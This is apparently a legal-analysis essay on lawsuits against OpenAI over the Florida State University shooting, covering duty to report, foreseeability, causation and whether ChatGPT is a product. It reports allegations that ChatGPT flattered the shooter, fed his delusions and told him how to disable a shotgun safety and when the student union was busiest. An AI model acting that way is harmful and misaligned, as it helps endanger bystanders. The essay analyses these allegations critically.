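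Florida's legislature has moved partway toward Tarasoff. From 1988 a psychiatrist was allowed, but not required, to break confidence and give a warning if a patient made an actual threat against identifiable victims and the psychiatrist judged that the patient could carry it out and probably would soon. *Florida Statutes § 456.059* (2015) still used the word "may", but the legislature has since required psychiatrists to report specific threats to the police.

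Both sides can use that history. OpenAI can argue that Florida's legislature writes a duty to report when it wants one, and that this one covers psychiatrists. The plaintiffs can argue that the legislature has now rejected the idea that confidentiality matters more than preventing a killing. Schwartz made a similar argument in 1991 about the weaker statute. I think most lawyers would agree that OpenAI has the stronger argument under ordinary interpretation, because a detailed rule for one profession is an odd basis for an unwritten rule covering a software company.

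### Acting and failing to act

The rulings on the power cable and the psychiatrist can both be good law because the defendants' conduct differed. Florida Power buried a live cable and, on the jury's view, told McCain it was safe to dig near it. As far as the court knew, Burglass did not make Blaylock more dangerous and only failed to protect other people from him. Lawyers call the first kind of conduct misfeasance and the second nonfeasance.

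OpenAI is accused of both harmful acts and failures to act. The alleged acts are those of its product, ChatGPT, which allegedly told Ikner how to turn off a shotgun's safety and when the student union was busiest. The alleged failures are that OpenAI did not send the conversations to a reviewer, suspend the account or call the police. Joshi pleads the two together, saying that OpenAI should have built a product that would not take part in such discussions and would alert a human to them.

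A judge could find that OpenAI had no duty to report Ikner but still had to take reasonable care over what ChatGPT told him. This looks like the plaintiffs' best chance of keeping a negligence claim, because the psychiatrist cases concern duties to warn and control, and none of those defendants had answered a killer's questions about where to find a crowd.

OpenAI replies that giving someone accurate information does not create a risk in the relevant sense. In October it argued that the criminal use of factual information does not create liability, according to Law360. The student union, for example, is busy at lunchtime whether or not ChatGPT mentions it. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT went beyond supplying facts and "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions. If it did, OpenAI would look much less like a bystander. But the replies she quotes about shootings are informational in tone and don't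 urge him to do anything, so a judge might treat the allegation of encouragement as a conclusion that the quoted facts don't support.

Whether conduct counts as an act or an omission also depends on how it is described. A company that sells a car without brakes has acted, even though its conduct could also be described as a failure to install them. The plaintiffs similarly describe OpenAI's failure to escalate Ikner's conversations as the release of a chatbot with a bad escalation system. Florida's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 2005, when it sided with the family of a girl killed at an intersection where a power company's worker had cut the electricity to the traffic signal. The company had to take care to warn drivers because it had created the danger.

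If courts always let plaintiffs redescribe a failure to act as the release of a defective product, the rule that bystanders generally have no duty to protect others would no longer shield any business. A phone company, for example, could be liable for releasing a network that does not listen for murder plots. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that ChatGPT made an attack more dangerous or more likely, not just that a better ChatGPT might have prevented one.

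### The same questions put to other people

Suppose Ikner had asked a librarian for a manual for the shotgun, articles on how the press covers massacres and the student union's busiest hours, and she had found them for him. If he had asked on different days, almost no one would think her negligent. If he had asked for everything in one afternoon and she had felt uneasy, most people would want her to call the police, but the psychiatrist cases suggest that she would have no legal duty to do so. Her conduct would be harder to defend if she had understood what he was planning and then looked up the hours for him.

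Kitchen v. K-Mart makes it easier to hold a gun-shop clerk responsible. If a customer asks how many deaths would make the national news and the clerk then sells him a gun, a Florida court could easily find that the clerk owed a duty to the people he might harm. The case is much weaker if the clerk only explains how a safety works to someone who already owns the gun, a question gun shops answer every day.

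Ikner could have found nearly all the same facts with a search engine, and it is hard to imagine a court finding that the search engine owed his victims a duty merely because it returned the relevant pages. The plaintiffs therefore need to distinguish ChatGPT from a search engine. Mall alleges that ChatGPT is different because it composes its own replies and has a memory feature, on by default, that can draw on earlier conversations. Joshi gives an example in which ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. Search engines can also store a user's history, but they don't usually hold conversations about personal matters such as loneliness.

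The plaintiffs want to compare ChatGPT to a human tutor. In that comparison, a tutor helps Ikner with his homework for months, hears about the bullying and the depression, looks at his photographs of guns, and talks with him about Columbine. Ikner then asks how many people a school shooter has to kill to get on the news and when the student union is full. If the tutor answers "between 11:30 and 1:30", a jury could easily call him careless. Yet under Boynton he probably had no duty to report Ikner, since Burglass had none after what the court assumed was an explicit threat.

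It is unclear how much of the tutor's responsibility OpenAI should bear. If the tutor worked for a company, the company would normally be liable for his negligence on the job, even if its managers knew nothing about Ikner. But the law has no settled way to treat a chatbot as a negligent employee. The plaintiffs have to show that the people who designed, tested and released ChatGPT were careless, and they don't allege that any of those people read the conversations before the shooting. Joshi's claim that "any thinking human" would have seen the danger is therefore a better argument about what the tutor should have done than about what OpenAI's engineers knew.

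### OpenAI's practice of alerting the police

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In Clay Electric v. Johnson (2003), a truck killed a fourteen-year-old boy walking to his school bus stop before dawn, on a road where a streetlight was out. Clay Electric had a contract to maintain the lights. According to a Florida Senate report, the state's Supreme Court applied the "undertaker's doctrine", under which the company had assumed a duty to act carefully. The legislature later restricted suits over streetlights, but the general doctrine remains.

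OpenAI's statement about human review and police referrals poses a timing problem for Mall's negligent undertaking claim. OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after the shooting, and described its practice in the present tense. Mall would need to show that OpenAI already followed that practice in April. Discovery might well produce that evidence, but her claim must first survive the motion to dismiss.

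Mall also has to show that the undertaking covered Ikner. OpenAI said what it does when it detects a user planning violence, but it did not promise to detect every such user. By Mall's own account, the system never escalated Ikner's conversations. OpenAI can argue that it undertook only to review flagged cases, and that his was never flagged. Mall can answer that detection is part of the task, since a review team is of little use if no cases reach it. How well OpenAI's systems detect threats is a separate question about foreseeability.

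A harder problem is that a careless volunteer is usually liable only if he increased the danger, took over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or led people to rely on him. OpenAI's use of reviewers did not make Ikner more dangerous. Clay Electric lost even though a broken streetlight similarly leaves a road no darker than if nobody had ever installed it. But a city that pays a company to maintain its lights relies on the company to do so. The plaintiffs do not allege that the people in the student union, or the campus police, were relying on OpenAI.

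OpenAI also has a policy argument that if looking for threats creates a duty to find them, a company might be safer not looking. The doctrine does discourage some voluntary efforts, though perhaps not this one, because a chatbot company that stopped checking for violence would give plaintiffs a better argument that its product was unreasonably dangerous and would have to justify that decision to regulators. On what is known so far, the undertaking claim seems weaker than the claim about ChatGPT's answers, but Mall's lawyers were sensible to include it because it could survive a ruling that OpenAI had no general duty to report.

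### Knowing assistance and Twitter v. Taamneh

In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US antiterrorism law that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies knew ISIS used their platforms, but still recommended its material to users and did too little to remove it. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the relatives at the motion-to-dismiss stage, which the FSU cases have also reached.

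The Court drew on the common law of aiding and abetting, which it read as requiring conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. Its main example was Halberstam v. Welch (1983). A woman had handled the accounts and correspondence for her partner's trade in stolen goods, and a federal appeals court held her liable for a killing he committed during a burglary. She had knowingly helped his criminal business for years, although she did not plan the killing. The social media companies, by contrast, had provided ISIS with the same services they provided to everyone else, and the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who misused those services.

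ChatGPT's connection to the FSU shooting was closer than Twitter's to the Reina attack. The Reina plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan his attack, whereas ChatGPT allegedly wrote individual answers to Ikner about the building where the killings took place. But a close connection does not make up for a lack of knowledge, and nobody has alleged that an OpenAI employee knew what Ikner intended. OpenAI offered him the same service as its other users. Mall's alternative theory of willful blindness would need facts suggesting that OpenAI suspected something about Ikner and chose not to investigate.

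Taamneh interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind a judge applying Florida tort law. It also does not apply to ordinary negligence claims, because they do not require knowing assistance. OpenAI will still find it useful in arguing that it owed no duty, since the justices were reluctant to hold communications companies liable for everything their customers do.

It is unclear whether Mall and Askins kept their aiding and abetting counts when they amended their complaints. Joshi's original complaint had no such count, although she accused ChatGPT of "co-conspiring" with Ikner. Florida's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

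### Privacy and a duty to report

A duty to report dangerous users would affect many people who are not dangerous. To avoid lawsuits, OpenAI would want to review more conversations and report more of them to the police. Some would come from novelists, worried parents or students writing about Columbine. Others would come from unhappy people with violent thoughts they will never act on, who may stop confiding in anyone if they expect a visit from the police. Jorgenson made this argument about psychiatrists in Boynton, where he called confidentiality the cornerstone of their relationship with patients.

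The analogy is imperfect, since Florida law protects what a patient tells a psychiatrist but has no equivalent privilege for what a user tells ChatGPT. OpenAI also already examines conversations for threats and says it may report them, so its users do not have the privacy that Burglass's patients had. It makes one exception, for self-harm cases. In the same statement that Mall relies on, OpenAI said it was not referring these cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

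Schwartz thought the objection exaggerated even for psychiatrists, because he found it hard to see how warning about a genuine threat would damage treatment generally. He would have limited the duty to the circumstances in the 1988 statute, in which a patient makes an actual threat against identifiable victims and can, and probably will, carry it out. A duty that narrow would expose few innocent users. It would also do little for the FSU plaintiffs, who have not quoted any threat by Ikner. To cover him, a court would have to require reports based on a pattern of questions, and the privacy objection is strongest against such reports.

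The plaintiffs can avoid most of this difficulty by focusing on ChatGPT's answers. Refusing to tell Ikner when the student union was busiest would not have required OpenAI to show his messages to anyone.

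## What could be foreseen, and what caused the deaths

Even if a judge finds that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, the plaintiffs must show that the company should have recognized the danger and that its carelessness led to the deaths and injuries. OpenAI told the court in September that it could not have known what Ikner was planning, according to Law360. Joshi and Mall allege that his conversations, read together, made the danger plain. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* refers to "unmistakable red flags".

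OpenAI could be found negligent even if it did not know of the danger, provided that a reasonably careful company in its position would have known. The dispute is therefore partly about how well OpenAI monitored its users and how well it should have.

### How OpenAI screens conversations

The closest official description of how OpenAI monitored users in April 2025 is of a case from two months later, involving a different user who went on to carry out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

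OpenAI probably had a similar system when Ikner was using ChatGPT, but it has not said whether that system flagged him. A spokesman said the company identified the account after the shooting and gave it to the police, Claims Journal reported. That suggests nobody at OpenAI had noticed Ikner earlier, though an automated system may have flagged him without anyone following up.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published a year after the FSU shooting, describes the process in more detail:

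1. Automated tools scan what users write and do. They include classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
2. Trained staff read what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time.
3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

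By February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its test for calling the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Ikner's quoted messages are unusual in that they touch on all three: the student union, the guns and the busy hours. But he never says in them that he meant to do anything. The closest he comes is a question in Mall's complaint about how people would perceive a shooting at FSU with three or more victims. ChatGPT also gave three deaths as a rough threshold for national news coverage.

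Some of OpenAI's statements help the plaintiffs. In its 2026 post, the company acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse, which is close to Joshi's argument. In August 2025 it admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Both statements came after the shooting, and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence. Plaintiffs can still use those improvements to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The August admission may be easier to use because it describes how the system behaved rather than a later improvement.

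According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times from July to September 2026. The company did not say how many of these referrals concerned planned attacks, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report for the second half of 2026, due in early 2027.

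Other published figures instead count requests that the authorities made to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reported 75 and 10, respectively, for the previous six months.

Violence is easier to foresee when a user states a plan explicitly, as a Florida man did in March 2026. He told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a gym's parking lot with a gun. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, and the local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he did not own any guns. Ikner, who had access to guns, apparently never wrote anything as explicit as the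 Florida man's messages.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. If 1,000 of a service's one billion users were planning an attack, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of ChatGPT's performance.

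| Assumed group | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 999,999,000 | About 100,000 |

Of roughly 100,900 flagged users, 900 are planning an attack, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Sending the police to every flagged user would be indefensible, and the police would soon start ignoring OpenAI's reports.

Human review greatly improves accuracy. If reviewers keep 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones, 810 planners and about 1,000 innocent users remain, so about 45% of referrals would be correct. The reviewers would also dismiss 90 planners whom the detector had caught.

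At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,900 flags would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people, so it need not be very expensive. But the actual workload may be much heavier. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, reviewers would face a million false alarms.

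Combining signals also helps. Before any human review, the detector has flagged 900 users who are planning an attack and 100,000 who are not. Suppose half of the flagged planners also ask when a particular building is busiest, but only one in 1,000 of the other flagged users does. Then 550 users show both signals, and 450 of them are planning an attack, or 82%, up from 0.9%. But requiring both signals would miss the 450 flagged planners who don't ask. The gain would be smaller if innocent users tended to show both signals together, as a student writing a dissertation on campus shootings might.

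These calculations help OpenAI explain why it does not report everyone who asks about Columbine, but they do not settle what it should have known about Ikner. The 1% figure is an average over everyone the detector flags, most of whom would have written nothing like his messages. A reviewer who saw his photographs of guns, his questions about publicity and his question about the student union would be judging a much rarer combination.

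The acceptable error rate also depends on how the company responds. A 1% chance that someone is planning a massacre is a poor reason to send armed officers to his home, but a very good reason to have a person spend ten minutes reading his conversations or to stop ChatGPT from telling him when buildings are crowded.

The plaintiffs benefit from hindsight, because their lawyers chose a few exchanges from a log of some 13,000 messages knowing that a shooting had followed. According to Joshi's *Complaint*, some of the most alarming exchanges, including the one about a mass shooting at FSU, took place on the day of the shooting, so a review team might have had only hours or minutes to act on them. Neither complaint clearly dates the question about the union's busiest hours. A reviewer who saw the last month's messages together would probably have been worried. If nobody saw them together, it is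 less clear that OpenAI was careless. Whether it was depends heavily on facts the plaintiffs can get only through discovery.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs know that OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, for "gun violence activity and planning" according to one of the lawsuits. In February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to the authorities. About two dozen other people were injured. Bond reported these details for NPR.

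OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, but O'Leary wrote that it would refer it to them under the newer criteria. Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the authorities released her name.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but were overruled. The complaints filed in September blame the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon's statement, as Bond quotes it, does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

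The suits are in federal court in California, where OpenAI has filed a motion to dismiss. No ruling has been reported. The allegation that investigators were overruled remains unproven.

Foreseeability is easier to argue in the Tumbler Ridge cases than in the FSU ones, because someone at OpenAI had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban. Causation may be harder to argue, because eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and she could have changed her plans in that time. In the FSU cases, Ikner allegedly consulted ChatGPT within minutes of opening fire, but no one has produced evidence that OpenAI's staff had heard of him.

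The flag on Van Rootselaar's account came after the FSU shooting, so the flag can't show what OpenAI knew about Ikner. It helps Joshi and the survivors because it shows that the system could identify a violent user. They will want to know why the system flagged Van Rootselaar but, they allege, missed Ikner.

### Whether the victims would have survived otherwise

A defendant's carelessness is a "but for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A harm can have many such causes. Here they include Ikner's decision to attack and his access to his stepmother's guns.

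In Florida the plaintiff has to prove that this link is more likely than not, so a lost chance of survival isn't enough. The leading case is Gooding v. University Hospital Building (1984), in which a man died of a ruptured aneurysm after emergency room staff allegedly failed to examine him properly. Florida's Supreme Court held that a jury could not find the hospital liable, because his widow's expert did not testify that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved him. Joshi therefore can't win by showing, for example, that a better ChatGPT would have given her husband a 30% chance of escaping.

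Mall alleges that without ChatGPT, Ikner "would have been unable to carry out the horrific attack". This is hard to believe, since he had two guns and knew the campus, and a judge might disregard it as a conclusion without supporting facts. Joshi makes the more modest allegation that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in her husband's death. Florida's standard jury instructions combine both ideas, requiring that the negligence contribute substantially to the loss, so that the loss would not have occurred without it.

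Whether Chabba would have lived depends on what one thinks OpenAI should have done differently.

If ChatGPT should have refused to answer, Joshi has to prove that her husband, Chabba, would have survived if it had, not that there would have been no attack. OpenAI can say that Ikner would have looked elsewhere for the information and attacked anyway, but Chabba was a visiting executive, so an attack at a different hour might well have missed him. If ChatGPT's answer led Ikner to choose lunchtime, it may have been a but-for cause of Chabba's death even if Ikner was determined to shoot somebody. The timeline gives some support to the claim that the answer influenced his timing, since he reached the garage at about 11:00 and waited almost an hour, into the period from 11:30 to 1:30 that ChatGPT had described as busiest. But he may also have been hesitating, or have known as a student when people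 eat lunch.

The causal link is weaker if the claim is that OpenAI should have suspended Ikner's account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account after being banned, which shows how easily a banned user can return, and Ikner could also have switched to another chatbot.

A call to the police might have done more. Since 2018 Florida police have been able to ask a judge for a risk protection order, which requires a dangerous person to surrender firearms. The guns apparently belonged to Ikner's stepmother, but a call to the family might have been enough to get them locked away, since Ikner is a deputy sheriff's son, according to Claims Journal. Still, it is hard to say what officers would have done about a student who had threatened no one, whereas the man in the parking lot case had named his victim and set a deadline.

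The plaintiffs' difficulty is that reporting Ikner, which looks like the step most likely to have saved lives, is also the one OpenAI is least likely to have had a duty to take. OpenAI more plausibly had a duty to take care over ChatGPT's answers, but those are also the easiest for it to dismiss as information Ikner could have found elsewhere.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Proximate cause limits liability to but-for causes that are close enough to the harm, since but-for causes go back indefinitely. Ikner's attack depended on the people who built the student union, for example, but no one would think of suing them. To decide whether a cause is close enough, courts usually ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.

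An intervening cause is an event that comes between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. If the event was not foreseeable, it breaks the chain of causation and the defendant is not liable. Deliberate crimes often have this effect because people don't generally have to expect others to commit them, but under Florida law they don't always have it.

In Vining v. Avis (1977), the complaint alleged that Avis had left a rental car with the key in the ignition in an area known for car thefts. Someone stole it and injured Vining in a crash. Florida's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because a jury could find the theft and the crash foreseeable. A Florida appeals court applied similar reasoning to murder in Holley v. Mt. Zion Terrace Apartments (1980), after an intruder killed a tenant. The court explained that if the risk of a crime makes the defendant careless, the crime itself cannot relieve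 the defendant of liability.

Coker v. Wal-Mart (1994) is probably the most useful of these cases for the FSU plaintiffs. Wal-Mart had allegedly broken federal law by selling handgun ammunition to buyers under 21, who used it to kill Billy Wayne Coker in a robbery. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but Florida's First District Court of Appeal, which covers Tallahassee, revived it, holding that a jury should decide whether the killing was foreseeable. OpenAI would point out that Congress had forbidden the ammunition sale specifically because it thought young buyers were dangerous, while no statute barred ChatGPT from saying when the student union was busy.

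Florida's Supreme Court took a stricter view in Department of Transportation v. Anglin (1987). A family's truck stalled after going through a pool of water at a railroad crossing, and another driver hit it while they were trying to get it moving. The court held that the water had only provided the occasion for the other driver's negligence. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers likewise only provided the occasion for Ikner's decision to kill. The comparison is weaker if he used the answers to choose the time or place of the shooting.

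The scale of a massacre can be an argument against liability. Victims of the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, sued its operator, Cinemark, over its security. A federal judge at first let the case proceed because a jury might find such an attack foreseeable. In 2016 the same judge ended the case before trial, reasoning that the gunman's elaborate planning so outweighed any failure by Cinemark that no reasonable jury could find the company a substantial cause. The ruling applied Colorado law, but a Florida judge could find it persuasive. The plaintiffs would reply that Cinemark took no part in the gunman's planning, whereas ChatGPT allegedly took part in planning the Florida State shooting.

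In Colon v. Twitter (2021), an Eleventh Circuit case, victims of the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando sued social media companies over the Islamic State's use of their platforms. They lost, partly because they had not properly argued proximate cause under Florida law. The decision shows that plaintiffs need to plead causation carefully, but it gives little guidance on what would have been enough.

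Foreseeability therefore matters to both duty and causation, and each side prefers a different version of it. *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) quotes Joshi as saying that OpenAI "knew this would happen". This is plausible if it means that some user would eventually misuse ChatGPT to plan violence, a general risk that bears mainly on duty. OpenAI's reply that it could not have known Ikner's plan concerns a specific attack and bears mainly on causation.

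Florida's test for proximate cause falls between these two extremes, so each side partly misses the other's point. Under McCain, the buried-cable case, the test is roughly whether people would expect similar harm if the defendant did the same thing again in a similar context. The plaintiff need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. Almost nobody would expect a shooting if the context is only a user asking when a student union is busy, but many people would if the same question came from a lonely student who had uploaded photographs of guns, discussed Columbine and asked how many deaths make the news. A lot may therefore depend on how much of Ikner's history the court counts as part of the context.

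### Information that anyone could find

OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT gave Ikner factual answers that he could have found "broadly across public sources on the internet". This fits the company's October argument, reported by Law360, about the criminal use of factual information. Applied to causation, the argument is that Ikner would have learned the same things without ChatGPT, which is more convincing for some answers than for others.

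| ChatGPT's alleged answer | Where else Ikner could have learned it | Possible link to the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| How to load the shotgun and turn off its safety | Manuals, videos | Very weak: the shotgun did not fire |
| The Glock has no safety and suits quick use under stress | Manuals, gun forums | Weak: he used the Glock, but could have worked this out by handling it |
| How many deaths bring national coverage | Scattered news reports and FBI definitions | It may have influenced the scale he aimed for |
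| When the student union is busiest | Observation, or a map service | It may have influenced when he attacked |

The shotgun instructions are probably the least important part of the complaints for causation, though many readers find them the most shocking. The shotgun failed to fire, so the advice caused no deaths, but a jury could still treat it as evidence of what ChatGPT should have detected.

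The answer about publicity is harder to dismiss as a copy of something on the internet, because ChatGPT combined an FBI definition with its own account of how editors behave and gave Ikner a number. He could have pieced this together himself, but people may be more likely to act on a plan when they don't have to do the tedious part. The answer about the union is simpler, and its importance depends on whether he used it.

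Florida's authorities have described that exchange in stronger terms than the plaintiffs' quotation supports. According to PBS, they said ChatGPT told Ikner which time and location would maximize victims. The question quoted in Joshi's complaint, "What time is busiest in the FSU student union?", does not mention victims. If the logs contain a question that does, it would help the plaintiffs more than anything they have quoted so far.

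In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even if that detail is available elsewhere online, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The restrictions cover the weapons that attackers used and detailed comparisons of the harm they caused. The company evidently thinks that withholding public facts can do some good. This does not prove that withholding them would have stopped Ikner, and OpenAI might have made the change to reassure the public. Rule 407 would also limit how the plaintiffs could use the change at trial.

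The argument that the information was available elsewhere does not address the claim of emotional encouragement. Ikner could have found the Glock manual and the union's busy hours online, but those sources would not have given him praise or replies that drew on his conversion to Christianity. Joshi alleges that months of flattery "emboldened" Ikner and fed his delusions.

Joshi has difficulty connecting ChatGPT's flattery to the killings. The flattering replies she describes are about Ikner's appearance, religion and mental health, and none of those quoted praises violence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged harmful activity. Joshi would need messages in which Ikner's plans developed in response to the flattery, or testimony from Ikner himself. He has pleaded not guilty and can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, so he is unlikely to explain his motives before his criminal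 trial.

### What a judge can decide now

Most of these disputes about causation are not suitable for a motion to dismiss. For now, a judge has to assume that ChatGPT gave the answers Joshi describes and that Ikner used them in his planning, as she alleges. The judge has no evidence yet on whether Ikner would have found the information elsewhere, whether a reviewer would have understood the danger, or whether the police would have acted in time.

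A judge can still reject a claim that relies on speculation to fill a gap in the alleged facts. The claim that OpenAI should have suspended Ikner's account looks vulnerable on this ground unless the plaintiffs explain why he could not have opened another one. A judge could also rule as a matter of law that a deliberate massacre was unforeseeable, but under McCain that is proper only if reasonable people could not disagree. After Vining and Coker, OpenAI is unlikely to get every claim dismissed on causation alone. Its argument about duty has a better chance at this stage. If evidence later shows that Ikner would have done exactly the same without ChatGPT, the strict liability claims would fail along with the negligence claims, because both require proof of causation.

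If a case reached a jury, OpenAI could owe large damages under Florida law even for a small role in the killings. Juries normally divide damages among everyone at fault, so a defendant 10% to blame pays 10%. But in Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), which involved a man shot by an unknown gunman in a Wal-Mart parking lot, Florida's Supreme Court held that negligent defendants could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman. The legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but not for software companies. Unless a court ruled that Merrill Crossings did not apply to OpenAI, a jury that found the company negligent could not assign any of the damages to Ikner.

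## Whether ChatGPT is a product, and a defective one

Joshi and the survivors can win their strict liability claims without proving that OpenAI was careless, but only if ChatGPT is a product and a defective one. OpenAI disputed both points in October, Law360 reported.

### Why the label matters

If ChatGPT is a product, evidence of careful testing becomes a much weaker defense. Some people would call product liability law "highly punitive", according to slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The law is easier on services, because someone harmed by an accountant or doctor normally has to prove negligence.

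West v. Caterpillar extended strict liability to bystanders. The plaintiff alleged that a road grader had a blind spot, inadequate mirrors and no reverse alarm. Those faults endangered people behind the machine more than the driver, so a rule that protected only buyers and users would have excluded the people most at risk. The FSU victims were also bystanders, but the grader itself hit the woman in West, whereas Ikner chose to shoot the people at the student union.

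### Product or service

OpenAI could make two main arguments. One is that ChatGPT is a service, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls and users never take possession of anything. The other is that the alleged harm came from words, which courts have usually refused to treat as products. Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, similarly argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

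In her complaint, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Askins asserts that ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI designs and distributes for profit, but she says little else on the point. Joshi devotes nine paragraphs to it in her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

She first cites OpenAI's website, which calls ChatGPT a "product". This is weak evidence, since banks also call mortgages products. Her point about mass marketing is stronger, because one reason for strict liability is that a company with millions of customers can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its prices. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions can do this just as one that sells water heaters can.

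Joshi also alleges that copies of ChatGPT are uniform and that OpenAI does not customize them. This helps her because a service is usually done for a particular customer, as when a lawyer drafts a will. But the plaintiffs also complain that ChatGPT tailored its replies to Ikner. Both can be true, because the same software can respond differently to different users. Still, OpenAI will probably quote the allegations about personalization as evidence that ChatGPT is a service.

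Finally, Joshi compares ChatGPT with physical goods because it has an icon and a place on the screen, and people operate it by swiping. She says that downloadable software counts as a "good" under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted. Courts have often applied the code to mass-market software. The comparison is weaker for ChatGPT because users download only an app that connects to the model, which stays with OpenAI.

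That arrangement also fits poorly with the traditional rule that a product must have been defective when it left the seller's hands. Askins pleads that ChatGPT was defective when it left OpenAI's control. Joshi pleads that OpenAI "retains control" of it, which is closer to how ChatGPT works. A judge could avoid this problem by treating a ChatGPT account as a kind of rental. In Samuel Friedland Family Enterprises v. Amoroso (1994), a case about a rented sailboat, Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease out products.

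### Things and the ideas in them

Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the book's American publisher, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). The judges thought strict liability suited the physical book but not the ideas and expression in it. They worried that authors would hold back useful ideas if any error could make them liable.

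The enthusiasts had pointed out that several courts treated flight charts as products after plane crashes. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarize American law, similarly defined a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software could qualify on that basis. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted the strict liability rule of an older Restatement, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word.

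James v. Meow Media (2002) is an uncomfortable precedent for the FSU plaintiffs because it also concerned a school shooting. A fourteen-year-old killed three students at his high school in Kentucky, and their parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit accepted that a game cartridge or a cassette can be a product, but the parents blamed the ideas they conveyed, and the court held that those ideas were not products.

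ChatGPT is harder to classify than a mushroom guide because it generated its answers in response to what Ikner typed, whereas an author wrote the guide and every reader gets the same text. It resembles a flight chart in that Ikner allegedly used its answers as a tool for a specific job. But the flight charts in those cases were inaccurate or misleading, and nobody claims that ChatGPT was wrong about the lunchtime crowds.

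### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a May 2025 order by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando. As courts usually do on a motion to dismiss, Conway took Garcia's allegations as true.

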